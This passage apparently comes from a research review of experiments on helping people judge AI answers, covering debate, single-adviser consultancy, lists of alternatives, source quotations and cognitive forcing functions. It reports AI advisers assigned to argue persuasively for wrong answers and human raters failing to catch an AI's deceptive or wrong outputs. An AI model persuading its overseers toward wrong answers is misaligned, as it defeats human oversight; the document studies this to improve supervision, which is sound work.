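Later experiments had much better results. Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about stories from the same collection but hid the stories from the judges. The debaters could read the full stories and quote from them. For comparison, some judges had a *consultancy*, a conversation with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer that could be right or wrong. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after a consultancy with a person.

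When AI models argued instead, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. Debate gave no advantage partly because the 2023 models seldom engaged with their opponents' arguments. They also argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that even a dishonest adviser with no opponent did little to lower judges' accuracy.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had AI models debate for three rounds, with a program checking their quotations against the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, whereas one might fear that making a single explanation more persuasive would make judges less accurate. Judges varied greatly in how well they resisted a lone adviser defending a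 wrong answer, but much less in how well they judged debates.

Three differences could explain why these experiments succeeded where Parrish and colleagues' failed:

| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Whole story, 90 seconds or 5 minutes | Only what debaters quoted | Only what debaters quoted |
| Who argued | People | People or AI | AI |
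| Turns | One or two | Several | Three |
| Main comparison | Quotations without arguments | One adviser | No help, or one adviser |

The number of turns probably matters least. Parrish and colleagues' judges gained nothing from the rebuttals, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. Stronger debaters may matter more, but human debaters produced good results in Michael and colleagues' study and poor results in Parrish and colleagues' study.

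Access to the text and the choice of comparison seem more important. A judge who cannot read the story learns about it only through the debate, so almost any honest quotation helps. Parrish and colleagues' judges could answer about three quarters of the questions with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues' 28-point gain therefore combines the effects of the quotations and the arguments, and their comparison does not show how much the arguments added.

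### Two sides or two pieces of evidence

A debate also gives the judge twice as many arguments as a consultancy. This alone should raise accuracy, even if judges are no better at evaluating any single argument. In the signal detection model from the beginning, a judge with one adviser asks whether the argument seems sound enough. A judge who hears both sides asks which argument seems sounder. If the two impressions are independent, right and wrong advice is equally common and the lone adviser's judge has a neutral threshold, then:

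z(accuracy with both sides) = √2 × z(accuracy with one side)

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges with a single human adviser reached 74% accuracy, which corresponds to a z-score of 0.64. Multiplying that by √2 to model a second argument gives 0.91, or 82% accuracy. Debate between people reached 84%, so most of its advantage could have come from judges reading a second argument.

The self-play study allows a better check because its AI judge also read arguments for both answers from advisers who did not debate each other.

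| | One adviser | Predicted with both sides | Both sides, no debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 73.5% | 81% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard questions | 56.7% | 59% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, the debate helped the judge barely more than seeing both sides did. It may have helped more on hard ones. The judge was an AI, and people may find rebuttals more useful or more tiring.

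### Debates about real claims

More recent experiments tested debate on subjects people already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to either one AI adviser or two that disagreed. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. Each figure covers 448 sessions, but people took part in several each, so the results are less certain than they would be with 448 separate people. Across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 points. It helped people with mainstream views most (by up to 15.2 points) but also helped skeptics (by 4.7).

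In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic airliners. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words per side. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it showed no clear change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

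The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so some of the rise may be a return toward chance. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Pooling all three groups, with sizes inferred from the percentages, gives a rise from about 48% to 59%. That is still a useful improvement, but people were still wrong about four times in ten.

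Carro and colleagues found that combining individual judges' verdicts improved accuracy, which reached 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. When people discussed the debate after reading it, their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

A list of possible answers is a simpler way to show more than one side. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people answered 122 questions on which a model was unsure, and saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because they adopted right answers. They gained 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second.

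Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by showing three answers in random order and hiding the model's ranking. They collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many about whether an AI had behaved deceptively or unsafely. When the model was wrong, the majority verdict of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with the three answers. When the model was right, seeing the answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points. At these rates, showing the answers raises overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 69% of the time, and it was right 65.3% of the time.

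When the model's top answer was wrong but the list also contained the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, which is worse than picking at random. The model's wrong top answer was apparently also the most convincing to people, wherever it appeared on the screen. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison as a randomized experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But the result suggests that offering alternatives helps little when nobody argues against the wrong answer.

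### Evidence without a verdict

A developer can remove the AI's conclusion and show the sources behind it, instead of adding another argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may always defer to an AI that has "spoon-fed" them an answer with a persuasive explanation. Showing sources without a conclusion should avoid this, because readers must still draw their own.

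*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten conditions for people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Groups averaging 72 people saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. It was right about only 60.5% of them, and anyone who copied its verdicts would have done worse than people working alone.

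| Shown to the rater | Effect when the assistant was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the assistant was right, people with quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the assistant was wrong, people with quotations were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without help. The published figures for people without help do not quite average to the 69.3% reported overall, so the gain when the assistant was right may be closer to five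 points than eight.

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the assistant was right (86%), but lost this advantage when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing outputs removed both the overreliance and the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both outputs. Raters did significantly worse in this condition, which resembles a one-turn debate, than with the quotations.

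In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, presumably because the raters found much of the same evidence themselves. A display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all, which shows that they still gave the assistant's verdict too much weight.

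Someone must also choose the quotations, and a misleading selection could steer readers without stating a conclusion. The highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment similarly drew attention away from facts the model had missed. Jain and colleagues' raters had some protection because they could search the web themselves.

### Making the evaluator think first

The remaining additions require effort from the reader, based on the idea that people can reason well about an AI's answer but often don't bother. A *cognitive forcing function* is a measure that interrupts quick acceptance, such as a delay before people can respond, a checklist, or a requirement to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

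In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested such devices on about 200 people recruited online, using a simulated AI designed to give some wrong suggestions. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, people handled the wrong suggestions better with the devices than with ordinary explanations, but disliked using them. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The devices therefore gave the least help to the people a developer might most want to reach, those who would otherwise accept an answer without much thought.

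People may also accept fewer errors because they trust the AI less in general. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, answering first reduced reliance on flawed advice under time pressure but hardly changed accuracy. Forcing everyone to stop also wastes the time of people who were already careful. The Harvard team behind the 2021 study has since built a system that uses test questions to estimate how much a person relies on the AI, and interrupts those who rely on it more.

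Unlike a delay, a question can direct attention to a particular weakness. In the earlier bridge example, the AI inferred from the construction dates that the North Bridge opened first. It could instead ask, "Does the bridge that builders start first always open first?" Danry and colleagues tested this approach in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), with 204 people who judged whether short arguments on divisive topics were logically valid. People recognized flawed arguments better when the AI asked a question than when it explained the flaw or gave no help.

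However, the AI in that experiment was always right, so its questions always directed people to something relevant. An AI that has misunderstood a problem may ask about the wrong thing. People could also get better at judging flawed arguments partly because a question about an argument makes them suspect that something is wrong with it.

People can also meet such a demand without thinking. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions for their writing, and some of the suggestions were flawed. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, their most common justification was a vague endorsement, and some repeated the AI's own reasons. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary", probably without examining each one.

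A more demanding approach gives people part of the problem to solve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* split questions into an average of nearly nine subtasks and gave people the ones where the model's confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 on factual searches, but fell by about 42 on difficult science questions. These figures are rough because the 122 test questions came from eight collections. The method had no effect on questions about deception, because the subtasks covered the content of a conversation, such as its gardening advice, and never whether the AI was acting suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried a similar method, but on one set of questions the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Here too, they corrected fewer of the model's errors than raters without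 help did.

### Better judgment or more caution

Some experiments report enough data to separate discrimination from acceptance bias. The values here are calculated from published acceptance rates or accuracies. A higher c means people were stricter about accepting answers.

| What changed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Sources added to an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | −0.17 to 0.10 | −0.86 to −0.79 |
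| Passages added to an explanation (Si and colleagues) | 0.74 to 0.95 | −0.76 to −0.65 |
| Quotations instead of no help (Jain and colleagues) | 0.85 to 1.18 | −0.14 to −0.23 |
| Arguments on both sides instead of one (Si and colleagues) | 0.74 to 0.76 | −0.76 to −0.23 |
| Arguments on both sides instead of one (Palod and colleagues) | 0.44 to 0.54 | −0.42 to −0.19 |

Sources improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) by 0.2 to 0.3 in all three experiments, and only slightly changed their overall readiness to accept answers. Arguments on both sides mainly made people less willing to accept answers. Each difference in d′ is uncertain, but the contrast makes sense because a source gives the reader information from outside the AI's argument, while a model that writes both sides may rely on the same mistaken belief for each.

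Debate is a partial exception. It helped human judges more than a single adviser did in most of the experiments, and because judges had to choose between two answers, they could not have improved just by becoming more suspicious of everything. But debate helped most clearly when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not read, and when the experimenters had often assigned the single adviser to argue for the wrong answer. People using an AI that is usually right would lose more by replacing its recommendation with a debate that presents both answers equally.

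The evidence on critiques and forcing devices is less complete. Critiques clearly help people find flaws, but the one experiment that made people choose between a right and a wrong solution found no significant benefit. Forcing devices reduce the acceptance of wrong suggestions, but it is unclear how much of that reduction comes from better judgment.

Showing reasoning for only one side therefore seems to cause a good part of overreliance. When Jain and colleagues' raters saw the assistant's reasoning for both verdicts, they stopped overrelying on it, but they also stopped benefiting from it when it was right. Seeing both sides removed their bias toward acceptance but, unlike the quotations, did not help them tell which verdict was correct.
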